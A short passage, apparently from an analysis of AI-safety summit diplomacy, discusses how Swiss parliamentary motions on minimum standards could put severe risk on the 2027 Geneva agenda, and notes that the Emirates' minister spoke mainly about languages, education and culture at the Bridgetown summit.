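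If severe risk gets a larger place in Geneva, the Swiss parliament will probably be the reason. The motions on minimum standards, which the cabinet is willing to accept, would put the subject on the host's own agenda for 2027, but they would not bind the Emirates the following year. The Emirates signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, but at Bridgetown their minister, Noura Al Kaabi, talked mainly about languages, education and cultural heritage, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).
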